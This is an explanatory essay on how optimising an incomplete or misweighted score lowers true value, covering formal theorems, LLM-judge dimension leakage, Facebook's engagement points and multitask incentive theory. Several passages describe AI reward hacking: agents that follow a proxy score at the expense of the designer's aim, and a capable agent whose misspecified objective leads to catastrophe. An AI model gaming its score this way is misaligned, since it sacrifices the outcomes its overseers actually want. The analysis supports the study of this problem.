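The compactness condition holds if three requirements are met. First, sensitivity never rises as a dimension improves, and it eventually approaches zero. Second, the value and cost of each dimension don't depend on the levels of the others. Third, a unit of improvement in any dimension always costs at least some fixed positive amount. These requirements aren't necessary. Neth's example violates the third, because a unit of $x$ costs next to nothing when $x$ is very negative, but it still satisfies compactness.

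Diminishing returns are plausible for code. The first clear variable names in an illegible program probably help its readers more than the last few in a tidy one. The second requirement is harder to believe, since readability may be worth little in a program that doesn't work. The NeurIPS reviewer was unimpressed by the theorem for a different reason, paraphrasing it as the claim that moving arbitrarily far must be disastrous unless there is a way to do so without disaster. The paraphrase is a little unkind, but it identifies the difficulty, which is that the theorem's conclusion depends mostly on its condition. The theorem is useful to an evaluator who has an independent reason to think that the condition holds.

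### Neth's objections

Neth has two complaints about Theorem 2. The first is that it applies only if the floors are low enough, and in a particular case they might not be. Suppose the recommendation system starts at (3, 3, 3, 3) instead, with a true value of 12. Optimising $A + B$ still takes it to (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), worth 14.1, so its designers end up better off than they started. They lose all the diversity and well-being, but the system had little of either to begin with, and the floor at zero stops them from falling further.

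Neth also objects that compactness excludes any true value that is *bounded below*, meaning there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose no state is worth less than zero. Then every feasible state is worth at least zero, so the condition requires the set of all feasible states to be compact. But without the floors that set is unbounded, and so not compact, because lowering any dimension of a feasible state leaves it feasible.

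This excludes many of the quantities that evaluators use. A quality rating from 0 to 100 is bounded below, and so is the share of edits that a maintainer would accept. Neth shows how odd the exclusion is by replacing the true value $x + y$ with

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x+y)}}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. The new formula ranks every pair of states exactly as the old one did. Optimising $x$ leads to the same lopsided state, and people have the same reasons to regret it. Yet the old formula satisfies compactness and the new one doesn't.

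Part of this follows from the theorem's conclusion that true value can fall below any number, which is impossible if there is a worst possible value. But evaluators want to know whether optimisation will leave them worse off, and a bounded loss can still be serious. They rarely need to know whether the harm is unlimited.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth keeps Theorem 1 and replaces compactness with two conditions that ask directly what it would mean for omitted dimensions to reach their floors.

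*Minimal Balance* is the condition that in every state with the highest possible true value, at least one omitted dimension is above its floor. Under Theorem 1, every omitted dimension is at its floor in the state where the optimiser settles, so that state can't be one of the best. The recommendation system satisfies the condition because its only best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). Minimal Balance also holds when the system starts at (3, 3, 3, 3), where optimisation is an improvement, so it doesn't show that people would have been better off without the score.

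*Actual Balance* says that some omitted dimension is above its floor in the status quo, and that every possible state with that dimension at its floor is worse than the status quo. The optimiser finishes in such a state, so the true value ends up lower than it began.

For the start at (3, 3, 6, 6), take well-being as the dimension in question. The best state with no well-being is (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0), worth 17.3. The start is worth 18, so Actual Balance holds and optimisation must end with a lower true value than it started with. At (3, 3, 3, 3), worth 12, the condition fails. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as a start at (4, 4, 4, 4) shows. That start is worth 16, less than 17.3, so Actual Balance fails, but optimising $A + B$ still lowers true value to 14.1. This can happen because the condition compares the start with every state that has no well-being, including states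 with plenty of diversity that optimising this score would never reach.

Neth also defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the true value of the best state minus the true value of the state the optimiser reaches, and *actual proxy loss* is the true value of the starting state minus that same value.

| Start | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 6, 6), worth 18 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
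| (4, 4, 4, 4), worth 16 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| (3, 3, 3, 3), worth 12 | 5.9 | −2.1 |

A negative actual loss is a gain. In the last row, the designers have improved on what they had but are still far from what they could have had. The ideal loss also shows how much a better score would be worth. Measuring and optimising the true value would be worthwhile if the resources required were worth less than 5.9, in the same units.

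The balance conditions assume less about true value than compactness does. Compactness requires true value to be a quantity with meaningful differences, like temperature, so replacing it with another formula that gives the same ranking can make the condition fail. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. This helps evaluators, because a maintainer can usually say which of two edits is better but would struggle to say by how many units.

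These conditions may not hold. Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing the dimensions to parties bargaining over a fixed budget, and suggests that a good settlement wouldn't leave all the unrepresented parties with nothing. The analogy is suggestive, but there is no reason each dimension should get a fair share. If a dimension takes a lot of resources to improve and people care about it only a little, the best state may well have none of it. Neth constructs a case like this, in which compactness holds but Minimal Balance fails.

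The argument for Actual Balance is that the status quo is usually somewhat well-rounded. Neth's example is an academic department that rewards the number of papers its members publish. The department might gain by publishing more papers that are each a little less significant, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing significance altogether. Theorem 1 therefore implies that optimising the number of papers will eventually make the department worse off.

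For code, the answer depends on who will use it. The maintainers in METR's study rejected some working edits for poor quality. If an edit with the worst possible readability is unacceptable however well it works, then Actual Balance holds for a developer whose assistant already produces some acceptable edits. If the assistant's code is illegible to begin with, the first half of Actual Balance fails, and training the assistant to pass more tests may only improve things. For a script that someone will run once, even Minimal Balance may fail.

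The step from Actual Balance to its conclusion is very short, so the argument is easy to check, and most of the disagreement will be about the condition itself. To apply the condition, evaluators have to know that an omitted dimension exists and judge how bad things would be with that dimension at its floor. They may never have seen such a state, and by assumption they have no measurement of the dimension.

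### How soon does the decline come?

All these results concern where optimisation ends up, a limitation Neth acknowledges by quoting Keynes's remark that "in the long run we are all dead". Neither theorem determines whether true value starts to fall after a day or a century, because the model assumes so little about how the optimiser moves.

The path can change the whole shape of the curve. In each of the following cases the optimiser raises $A + B$ throughout and finishes at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0):

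| Start | Path | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | In a straight line to the end | Rises steadily from 12 to 14.1 |
| (3, 3, 6, 6) | Spends the unused budget, then lowers C and D gradually | Rises from 18 to 20, then falls to 14.1 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | Lowers C and D gradually | Falls steadily from 20 to 14.1 |
| (3, 3, 6, 6) | Drops C and D to zero while A and B rise only to 3.1 | Falls from 18 to 6.2, then recovers to 14.1 |

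The last path is wasteful because the optimiser destroys diversity and well-being long before it needs the resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's basic model allows this waste, but they exclude it when they discuss remedies such as updating the score over time.

Real optimisation methods are more regular. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods that optimise when a model answers rather than during training, with a single setting controlling the optimisation strength. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions including a bounded true reward, average true reward changes direction at most once as this strength increases. If true reward rises and then falls, the paper calls the turning point the *hacking threshold*. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise lists four possibilities: steady improvement, immediate decline,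 improvement followed by decline, and decline followed by improvement. It stresses that an imperfect score alone doesn't make any one of them inevitable.

If true value had only one turning point, its decline would be easier to deal with, because further optimisation wouldn't reverse it. Someone would still have to notice the decline, since the theorem doesn't specify where the threshold is and the score keeps rising on both sides of it.

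### Outcomes that nobody can be sure of

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also has no uncertainty, so the optimiser always gets the state it chooses. Neth sketches a simple extension in which each number in the list is the expected value of a dimension, its average over everything that might happen, and the theorems still hold unchanged.

The extension can't represent every preference about uncertain outcomes. Suppose half of an assistant's edits work and half are readable. These could be the same edits, which would leave the other half useless, or different edits, which would leave every edit either broken or unreadable. The expected values are identical in the two cases, so the extended model must treat them as equally good. A maintainer who can merge only edits that both work and are readable would much prefer the first case.

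*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models an AI agent that knows its environment very well but learns what its designer wants only through an imperfect score of outcomes. The paper gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises almost any such score causes a catastrophe, defined as performance below a safety threshold. To avoid this, the designer would have to convey an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. Under the same conditions, an agent that acts at random is safe because it isn't competent enough to do much damage, and limiting an agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results. The argument applies to misspecified scores in general, whether or not they leave out a whole dimension.

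### A complete score can fail too

Omitted dimensions go to their floors. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a score covering every dimension would be safe in a closely related model, using tradeoff proxies that go up with every dimension but weight them wrongly.

Optimising a proxy like this always leads to the *frontier*, the set of states in which no dimension can rise without another falling, so it never wastes resources. But Cross and colleagues proved that if the possible states are bounded, then for every state on the frontier, even the worst, there is a tradeoff proxy whose optimisation leads there. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant using a proxy that includes both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. With the wrong exchange rate between the two, the system will serve as many meals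 as it can and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

This result is weaker than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. Theorem 1 applies to every incomplete score that meets its assumptions, whereas Cross and colleagues show only that bad complete scores exist, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown such scores to be likely. But the damage can be larger. If the designers of the recommendation system scored it by $100A + B + C + D$, optimisation would take it to about (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with a true value of 10.3. Optimising the score that left out diversity and well-being, but weighted the other two dimensions correctly, gave a true value of 14.1.

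## Can new weights make up for a missing dimension?

New weights would completely fix the last example, $100A + B + C + D$, because its only flaw is that the first weight is a hundred times too high. Reweighting can do less for a score that leaves out a dimension, because it uses no new measurements and so adds no new information.

### Ties that no weights can break

Suppose a developer measures how well an assistant's edits work and how well they preserve the rest of the program, but not how readable they are. Two assistants have these averages out of 10:

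| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 8 | 8 |
| Preserves | 6 | 6 |
| Readable (not measured) | 9 | 2 |
| Score: works + preserves | 14 | 14 |
| Score: 5 × works + preserves | 46 | 46 |
| Score: works + 5 × preserves | 38 | 38 |
| Target: sum of all three | 23 | 16 |

The assistants tie under every set of weights because their scores on each measure are identical. Replacing the sum with a product, a minimum or a pass mark doesn't help, since any formula gives equal results for equal inputs. To tell the assistants apart, an evaluator would have to measure readability.

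A small difference in the measured dimensions can be worse than a tie. If a third assistant scores 8.1 and 6.1 but writes illegible code, every set of positive weights puts it ahead of A. Reversing that order would require a negative weight, which would penalise code for working.

The argument holds only if scores are equal on each measured dimension, not just in total. The two models in Anthropic's table that differed by only 0.6 points on the AA-Briefcase rubric may have met quite different criteria. If so, new weights could separate them.

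### Using a correlation

Reweighting can help if the omitted dimension is correlated with a measured one. Let $x$ be measured and $z$ omitted, with both expressed as distances from their averages and scaled to have a variance of 1. Let $r$ be the correlation between them, and suppose the target is $x + z$. If the score is $wx$, its average squared error is

$$E\big[(x + z - wx)^2\big] = (1-w)^2 + 2r(1-w) + 1$$

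This is smallest when $w = 1 + r$. If the correlation $r$ is 0.6, the best weight is 1.6, which is 1 for $x$ itself plus 0.6 for the amount of $z$ that usually accompanies it. The score then accounts for $(1+r)/2$, or 80%, of the variation in the target.

With a single measured dimension, the larger weight improves the estimate of each item's value but doesn't change the ranking, because $1.6x$ orders items the same way as $x$. With a second measured dimension, the ranking can change. Suppose the target is $x + y + z$, where $y$ is measured and uncorrelated with $x$ and $z$. The best score is then $1.6x + y$. Equal weights rank an item with $x = 0$ and $y = 1.3$ above one with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, while the new weights rank the second item higher, 1.6 to 1.3. If $z$ rises linearly with $x$, the new weights are right on average, since the second item's expected $z$ is 0.6.

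Suppose someone raises $x$ by 1 without changing $z$. The score goes up by 1.6, but the target goes up by only 1. If the change also lowers $z$ by 1.5, the score still goes up by 1.6, but the target falls by 0.5. Whenever $z$ falls by more than 1, people who rely on the score will reward a change that lowers the target.

The weight of 1.6 was correct for the original population, where items with a higher $x$ also tended to have a higher $z$. Whether it stays correct depends on why $x$ and $z$ were correlated. If the reason is that skilled programmers write code that both works and reads well, then training an assistant to pass more tests may not make its code more readable, because the training doesn't act on the skill that produced both qualities. But if getting code to work requires simplifying it, then raising $x$ will also raise $z$, and the weight may remain about right.

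Choosing among existing edits is safer than training because it doesn't change the edits. If the straight line holds throughout the batch, the chosen edits will have the expected amount of $z$. But the line may not hold for the few most extreme edits, and a developer who keeps only the highest scorer will pick one of these.

Under a limited budget, the weights that predict best can be slightly worse to optimise. Suppose $x$, $y$ and $z$ are now levels with floors of zero, and the budget is $x^2 + y^2 + z^2 \le 100$. Optimising $x + y$ gives (7.07, 7.07, 0), with a true value of 14.1. Optimising the better predictor, $1.6x + y$, gives about (8.5, 5.3, 0), with a true value of 13.8. The best state has all three at 5.77 and a true value of 17.3. No positive weights on $x$ and $y$ alone can reach it, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 holds for every set of positive weights.

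### Stated weights and actual influence

Correlations between dimensions can also make a dimension's influence on the result differ greatly from its stated weight. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, examined this in composite indices, which combine several statistics about a country or a university into one number. They define a dimension's influence as the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if that dimension were held constant. When the relationship between the dimension and the index is linear, this share equals their squared correlation.

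In their illustration, a dean scales professors' scores for publications, teaching and administration to have the same spread, then averages them with equal weights. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. Publications then have an influence of 0.23, while teaching and administration each have an influence of 0.66. A professor could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, although the formula gives them equal weight. Unequal spread causes a similar problem, because a dimension on which everyone scores about the same can hardly affect the ranking.

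The real indices show both kinds of mismatch. In the 2009 Human Development Index, income had three times the weight of school enrolment, but their influence was almost the same (0.84 and 0.81) because all the components were strongly correlated. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". In the 2008 Times Higher Education university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had 20% of the weight but only about 9% of the total influence. The Sustainable Society Index gave equal weight to sustainable use of resources and to what it called a sustainable world. But because some of its components were negatively correlated, the first had an influence of about two-thirds and the second less than a tenth.

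Designers can't always correct this by choosing better weights. For five indices built as weighted sums, Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would give each component its stated share of influence. In four of the five, some of those weights were negative, so a country or university would have lost points by improving on those components. The calculation assumes all the relationships are linear, which is only approximately true for several of these indices.

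A weight's exact meaning is the rate at which the index exchanges one dimension for another. Paruolo and colleagues' measure describes how an existing population is ranked, but a university that wants to climb the table will care about the exchange rate. A weight that makes little difference to this year's ranking can therefore still have a large effect on what universities do next.

An omitted dimension can also have influence with no weight. In the earlier example, the score depends only on $x$, but its squared correlation with $z$ is 0.36. So a developer who finds that high-scoring code tends to be readable hasn't shown that the score measures readability.

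### When weights hardly matter

Psychologists who predict outcomes such as students' grades have long known that the exact weights often make little difference. In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) argued that equal weights usually predict almost as well as the best ones if the measures have the same scale, point in the right direction and are positively correlated. For a single standardised measure, the loss is the square of the error in the weight, so an error of 0.1 loses only 1% of the variance.

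Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, an article from 1979, gives a simple example. The scores $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have opposite priorities, but their correlation is 0.80 even if $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated. If $X$ and $Y$ are standardised and have a correlation of $\rho$, the correlation between the two scores is

$$\frac{4 + 5\rho}{5 + 4\rho}$$

This is 0.95 when $\rho = 0.6$, so the two scores rank most things alike. When $\rho = -0.6$ it is only 0.38.

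Dawes also reports on attempts to predict the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten measures, such as test scores and peer ratings. Predictions using weights with random sizes but sensible signs had an average correlation of 0.51 with the actual grades. Equal weights reached 0.60. The best possible weights for those students reached 0.69, but weights estimated from some students and tested on others reached only 0.57. Other students who predicted the grades by judgement averaged 0.33.

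Dawes concludes that choosing what to measure matters more than choosing the weights. In the 1970s, Denver's police and their critics argued over which bullet officers should use. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had ballistics experts rate the options for stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet with more stopping power and a lower risk of injury than the one in use, and the city adopted it. All but eight bullets were worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and harm, so any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight.

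These findings are consistent with Cross and colleagues' proof that wrong weights can lead an optimiser to the worst state on the frontier, because Wainer and Dawes considered populations in which good qualities tend to occur together. On the frontier those qualities compete, so the weights determine which ones the optimiser gives up. An evaluator who finds that the ranking of existing systems barely changes under different weights shouldn't conclude that the weights are safe to optimise.

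### When a judge's scores influence one another

Reweighting also depends on each score measuring the dimension it is named after. This is doubtful when a language model does the scoring. Developers often ask a model to rate a text separately for qualities such as relevance, coherence and fluency. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, tested whether the ratings are really separate. In one of their examples, a model asked to rate a summary's relevance also criticised it for being disjointed, which is a fault of coherence.

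Their measure, CorrGap, compares the AI judge with human raters. To test ratings of relevance, they take these steps:

1. They convert each text's human scores to percentiles, and calculate how far its percentile for relevance is from the average of its other percentiles.
2. Among texts with the same human score for relevance, they put the half with the largest differences in one group and the rest in another.
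3. In each group, they calculate the correlation between the judge's relevance scores and the human ones. CorrGap is the difference between the two correlations, multiplied by 100.

A judge that considers only relevance should do about equally well in both groups, while one influenced by the other qualities should do worse on texts where those qualities differ most from relevance. The second step keeps the human relevance scores similarly spread in both groups, since a difference in spread could by itself change the correlations.

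Li and Chaturvedi checked CorrGap on FactScore, a method that splits a summary into individual facts and looks for each one in the source document. Fluency or coherence should hardly affect its scores. FactScore's CorrGap was between 5.0 and 5.9, which could be due to chance, compared with 12.0 to 22.4 for general-purpose judges of factual consistency.

They then tested ten language models with up to three judging methods each, making 24 combinations, on news summaries, conversations, stories and review summaries. The average CorrGap ranged from 11.9 to 21.7. Every combination had a statistically significant gap on at least one dimension, and on news summaries 22 of the 24 had one on all four dimensions. The best combination overall used GPT-5.4 Mini and still had an average gap of 15.0. Larger models generally agreed better with the human raters but didn't reliably have smaller gaps. The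 study covered open models with up to 70 billion parameters and two small versions of GPT-5.4, so it doesn't show how large the gap is for today's strongest judges.

Human raters might also let their view of one quality affect their view of another. Li and Chaturvedi found that raters agreed about equally well in both groups and took this as evidence against a strong effect, but raters who were all swayed in the same way would still agree.

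Suppose a judge's readability score is 0.7 × readability + 0.3 × correctness. A developer who wants readability to count twice as much as correctness might add twice this score to an accurate correctness score. The total would be 1.6 × correctness + 1.4 × readability, so correctness would still count for more. The developer could choose weights that undo the mixture if it were known and constant, but Li and Chaturvedi found that the dependence varies. It was stronger for good texts in news summaries and stories, and stronger for bad texts in conversations.

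Telling the judge not to let other dimensions affect its score barely changed the average gap in the three models tested. DimCheck worked better. In this method, a model deletes irrelevant evidence from the judge's written reasoning, one dimension at a time, before the judge scores the text again. This reduced the average gap from 18.3 to 16.4 for Llama 3.3 70B, from 16.1 to 14.2 for Gemma 3 27B and from 16.4 to 13.9 for Qwen3 32B. Agreement with human raters changed little, and most of the gap remained in all three models.

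### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

Facebook ran into most of these problems on a very large scale. In January 2018 it began ordering posts in its News Feed to encourage what it called meaningful social interactions. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to strengthen people's relationships and improve their well-being. The company was also worried that users were commenting and sharing less, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents.

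Facebook had no direct measure of whether an interaction was meaningful, so it gave points for things it could count. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the same leak, lists the values from an internal note, including these:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

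A comment was significant if it contained at least five tokens (roughly words). Facebook multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. To choose the values, it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and combined the answers with experiments on its own data. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, pointed out to CNN that the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

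The tie argument applies here because a kind comment and an insult of the same length, between the same two people, earned the same points. An insult could earn 9 points even after the discount for strangers, while a like earned 1 before any multiplier. CBS News reported from another internal document that when users commented to express dissatisfaction, the system counted their comments as meaningful engagement and showed those users more of the same.

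Before the change, a high weight on long comments could have been a good predictor of valuable conversation, if the two had usually gone together. Afterwards, publishers and politicians had a reason to provoke comments of any kind. The head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while its other material struggled, citing a post about white people that drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking it or arguing about race. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had moved its posts from half negative to 80% negative. In Facebook's own surveys in the summer of 2018, many users felt their feeds had got worse.

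This is good evidence that some publishers and parties responded to the points, but weaker evidence of how much the change harmed politics or users overall. The parties were describing their own behaviour, and BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in the algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also report benefits, including a slower decline in comments and more posts from close connections, which users found more meaningful. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. A spokeswoman told CNN that the new metric was not a "sea change", since the company already used likes, comments and shares to rank posts, and that Facebook had tested several versions before launch.

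Facebook later changed the weights repeatedly. It cut the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and in September 2020 it told staff that the value would soon be zero. This could reduce the reward for posts that drew angry emojis, but an angry comment could still earn 30 points. No single worldwide weight could suit the "haha" reaction, because its meaning varied. An employee noted in 2019 that people in Myanmar took it as an insult on posts that weren't jokes. Some other changes went beyond reweighting. In Gizmodo's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin catalogue documents that include a plan to exclude bullying and engagement bait from the metric, which required Facebook to detect them first.

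One of the weight changes did help with a quality that the points left out. Facebook had been promoting posts that it predicted people would comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for political and health content reduced the spread of false information, and the company made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Facebook could do this without checking whether each post was true because false and hostile material was unusually common among reshares.

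When staff proposed extending the change to other topics, Zuckerberg was open to testing it. But according to an internal memo from April 2020, Facebook wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions. Facebook was therefore using the incomplete score to judge a fix to that score, so a change that replaced many angry comments with a few friendly ones would have looked like a loss.

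In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Nick Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, rejected the Journal's account of the company's motives and accused the newspaper of selective quotation. He also argued that some proposed improvements have costs that outweigh their benefits. This principle is reasonable, but applying it requires a measure of costs and benefits that includes what the points omitted. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less emphasis to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of the ranking, told the Journal that on sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

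## Must adding a missing dimension improve the result?

Reweighting Facebook's points could not have separated kind comments from insults, because the points didn't measure kindness. An evaluator can instead measure the missing dimension and add it to the score. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this gives better results as long as the new term has the right weight and the optimiser runs to the end.

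### When each addition helps

In their recommendation system, true value is the sum of revenue (A), engagement quality (B), diversity (C) and well-being (D). The final state depends on how many of the four the designers score:

| Score | Final state (A, B, C, D) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 10 |
| A + B | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| A + B + C | (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0) | 17.3 |
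| A + B + C + D | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

By Theorem 1, optimising A + B leaves C and D at zero. Among states with C and D at zero, the score equals the true value, so the optimiser ends at the best of those states. After the designers add C to the score, the optimiser ends at the best state with D at zero. The states with D at zero include the old final state, so the new final state can't be worse. The same argument works if the true weights are unequal, provided the score uses them.

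A better score can still leave the designers worse off than when they started. If the system starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), worth 18, scoring three of the four dimensions leaves them with 17.3. Only scoring all four gives them more than 18.

The argument also covers only the final state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a separate result about small steps, for an optimiser that lowers omitted dimensions only as far as it must to raise scored ones. Small gains in the score then raise true value if the scored dimensions are the most sensitive ones, meaning those that give the most true value per unit of resource. Once the system has spent its unused budget, at (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6), the most sensitive dimensions are A and B, so a small gain in A + B raises true value. If the designers add C, which is no more sensitive than D, the optimiser may raise C from 6 to 7 by lowering D from 6 to 4.8. The score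 rises by 1 and true value falls by 0.2. A developer who plans to stop early therefore can't assume that a correctly weighted addition is harmless.

### Tasks that compete for attention

Economists studying pay reached a less favourable answer. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) considers an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing for the basic skills tested. Both could be right, because pay affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

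Suppose tests measure basic skills perfectly and nobody can measure higher-order thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward per unit of basic skills then simplifies to

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking, respectively. The fraction, which comes from the teacher's personal cost of effort, is the amount of effort on higher-order thinking that the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills.

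Suppose effort on basic skills is worth 1, effort on thinking is worth 3, and the teacher gives up half a unit of effort on thinking for each unit spent on basic skills. The best reward is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the school should penalise good test results even though it values basic skills. A teacher could easily avoid the penalty by letting the results get worse, and Holmstrom and Milgrom show that in cases like this the best reward can be zero. If teaching basic skills instead makes it easier to teach thinking, the fraction is negative and the best reward is larger than $B_1$.

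The formula assumes that teachers put some effort into higher-order thinking without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom make a similar assumption in their example of a home renovation. The contractor will happily do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how to divide it between speed and attention to detail. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing. Under a fixed fee, the owner can ask for a sensible division of effort and get it. Any bonus for finishing on time makes the contractor put all the effort into speed, which makes the job worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

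Some real contracts fit this theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food franchisees typically kept at least 90% of their sales, whereas managers of company-owned branches usually had no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee benefits from the branch's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it, while a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it. This isn't a test of the theory, since Holmstrom and Milgrom were explaining patterns that other researchers had already found.

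Under this result, the case for rewarding one dimension depends on whether anyone can measure the dimensions that compete with it. The result also suggests two alternatives to adding a term. An employer can encourage an unmeasured task by cutting the rewards for the tasks that compete with it, or can give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

### An agent that half follows the score

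Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt this theory to AI systems. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the dimensions, guided partly by the score and partly by the true aim. If $w_i$ is a dimension's true weight and $r_i$ is its weight in the score, the agent behaves as if the weight were

$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the dimension is in the score} \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

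The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the score drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing what the agent does with and without evaluation.

Suppose a team will maintain some code for years and values readability, which it can't measure, three times as much as speed or documentation. The true weights are then 1 for speed, 1 for documentation and 3 for readability. Let $\lambda$ be one half, and let each dimension contribute its weight times the natural logarithm of its share of the effort, so that returns diminish. An agent maximising a sum like this divides its effort in proportion to the effective weights.

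If the developers score only speed, at its true weight, the effective weights are 1 for speed, 0.5 for documentation and 1.5 for readability. If they add documentation at its true weight, its effective weight rises to 1.

| Dimensions scored | Effort on speed | Effort on documentation | Effort on readability | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | −4.97 |
| Speed and documentation | 2/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 | −5.05 |
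| All three | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | −4.75 |

The values are negative only because logarithms of fractions are negative. The best possible value is −4.75, so adding a real dimension at its correct weight has moved the result further from the best. Better documentation raises the value by 0.54, but the effort is taken away from speed and readability. Slower code lowers the value by 0.15, and less readable code lowers it by 0.46 because readability matters so much.

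The logarithm isn't essential, and strictly it breaks Wang and Huang's assumption that zero effort produces zero quality. A square root satisfies their assumptions and gives the same reversal. It also matches the budget in the recommendation example, where a dimension at level $s$ uses $s^2$ units. With 100 units and the same true weights, we can compare the two kinds of agent directly:

| Dimensions scored | Agent follows only the score | Agent half follows the score |
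|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 | 32.1 |
| Speed and documentation | 14.1 | 31.5 |
| All three | 33.2 | 33.2 |

The agent that follows only the score puts no effort into readability until the score includes it, so adding a documentation term doesn't reduce readability. The agent that half follows the score already puts some effort into readability, and the new term causes a small loss. But this agent still does far better in the first two rows, so the loss is no reason to prefer an agent that ignores the true aim.

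The reversal depends on the numbers and on letting the new term increase the score's total weight. In the logarithmic version, adding documentation would help if readability's true weight were below about 1.35, or if $\lambda$ were above about 0.94. It would also help if the weights in the score always had to sum to 5, as the true weights do. Scoring speed alone would then give −6.43, and splitting the weight equally between speed and documentation would raise this to −5.71. All the effort for documentation would come from speed, and readability would keep its 30%. Scores that divide by the maximum number of points, as HealthBench's does, work this way because each new criterion dilutes the others. Developers who add a new reward without reducing the weight of the old ones are closer to the harmful case.

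### The theory of the second best

Holmstrom and Milgrom describe their results as variations on the theory of the second best, which the economists Lipsey and Lancaster published in 1956. Suppose people want to maximise $F$, which depends on several quantities, under a constraint $G$ that limits them. At the best point, every pair of quantities satisfies

$$\frac{F_i}{F_n} = \frac{G_i}{G_n}$$

where $F_i$ is the value of a little more of quantity $i$ and $G_i$ is the amount of the budget that it uses. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if something prevents this condition from holding for one pair, it is in general no longer best to satisfy it for the others. They had markets in mind, but Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, emphasises that the theorem covers maximisation problems in general.

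In the coding example, the condition fails for speed and readability. As long as the developers score speed at its true weight and can't score readability, the agent spends two units of effort on speed for every three on readability, when the best ratio is one to three. Giving each dimension its true weight would be right if the developers could score everything. Since they can't, the best weight for documentation in the score is 0.25, a quarter of its true weight, which gives a value of −4.95. If they could also change the weight on speed, the best choice would be to set the weights on speed and documentation to zero. The agent would then follow the true aim, much like Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor on a fixed fee.

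Wiens also explains that the old conditions can still hold if the problem is separable, which roughly means that the quantities don't affect one another's value or cost. Economists consider this a special case, but it includes the coding example. The best share of effort for documentation is one-fifth whether or not the balance between speed and readability is right, though the weight that produces that share changes. If tidy documentation also made readable code easier to write, the best share could change as well.

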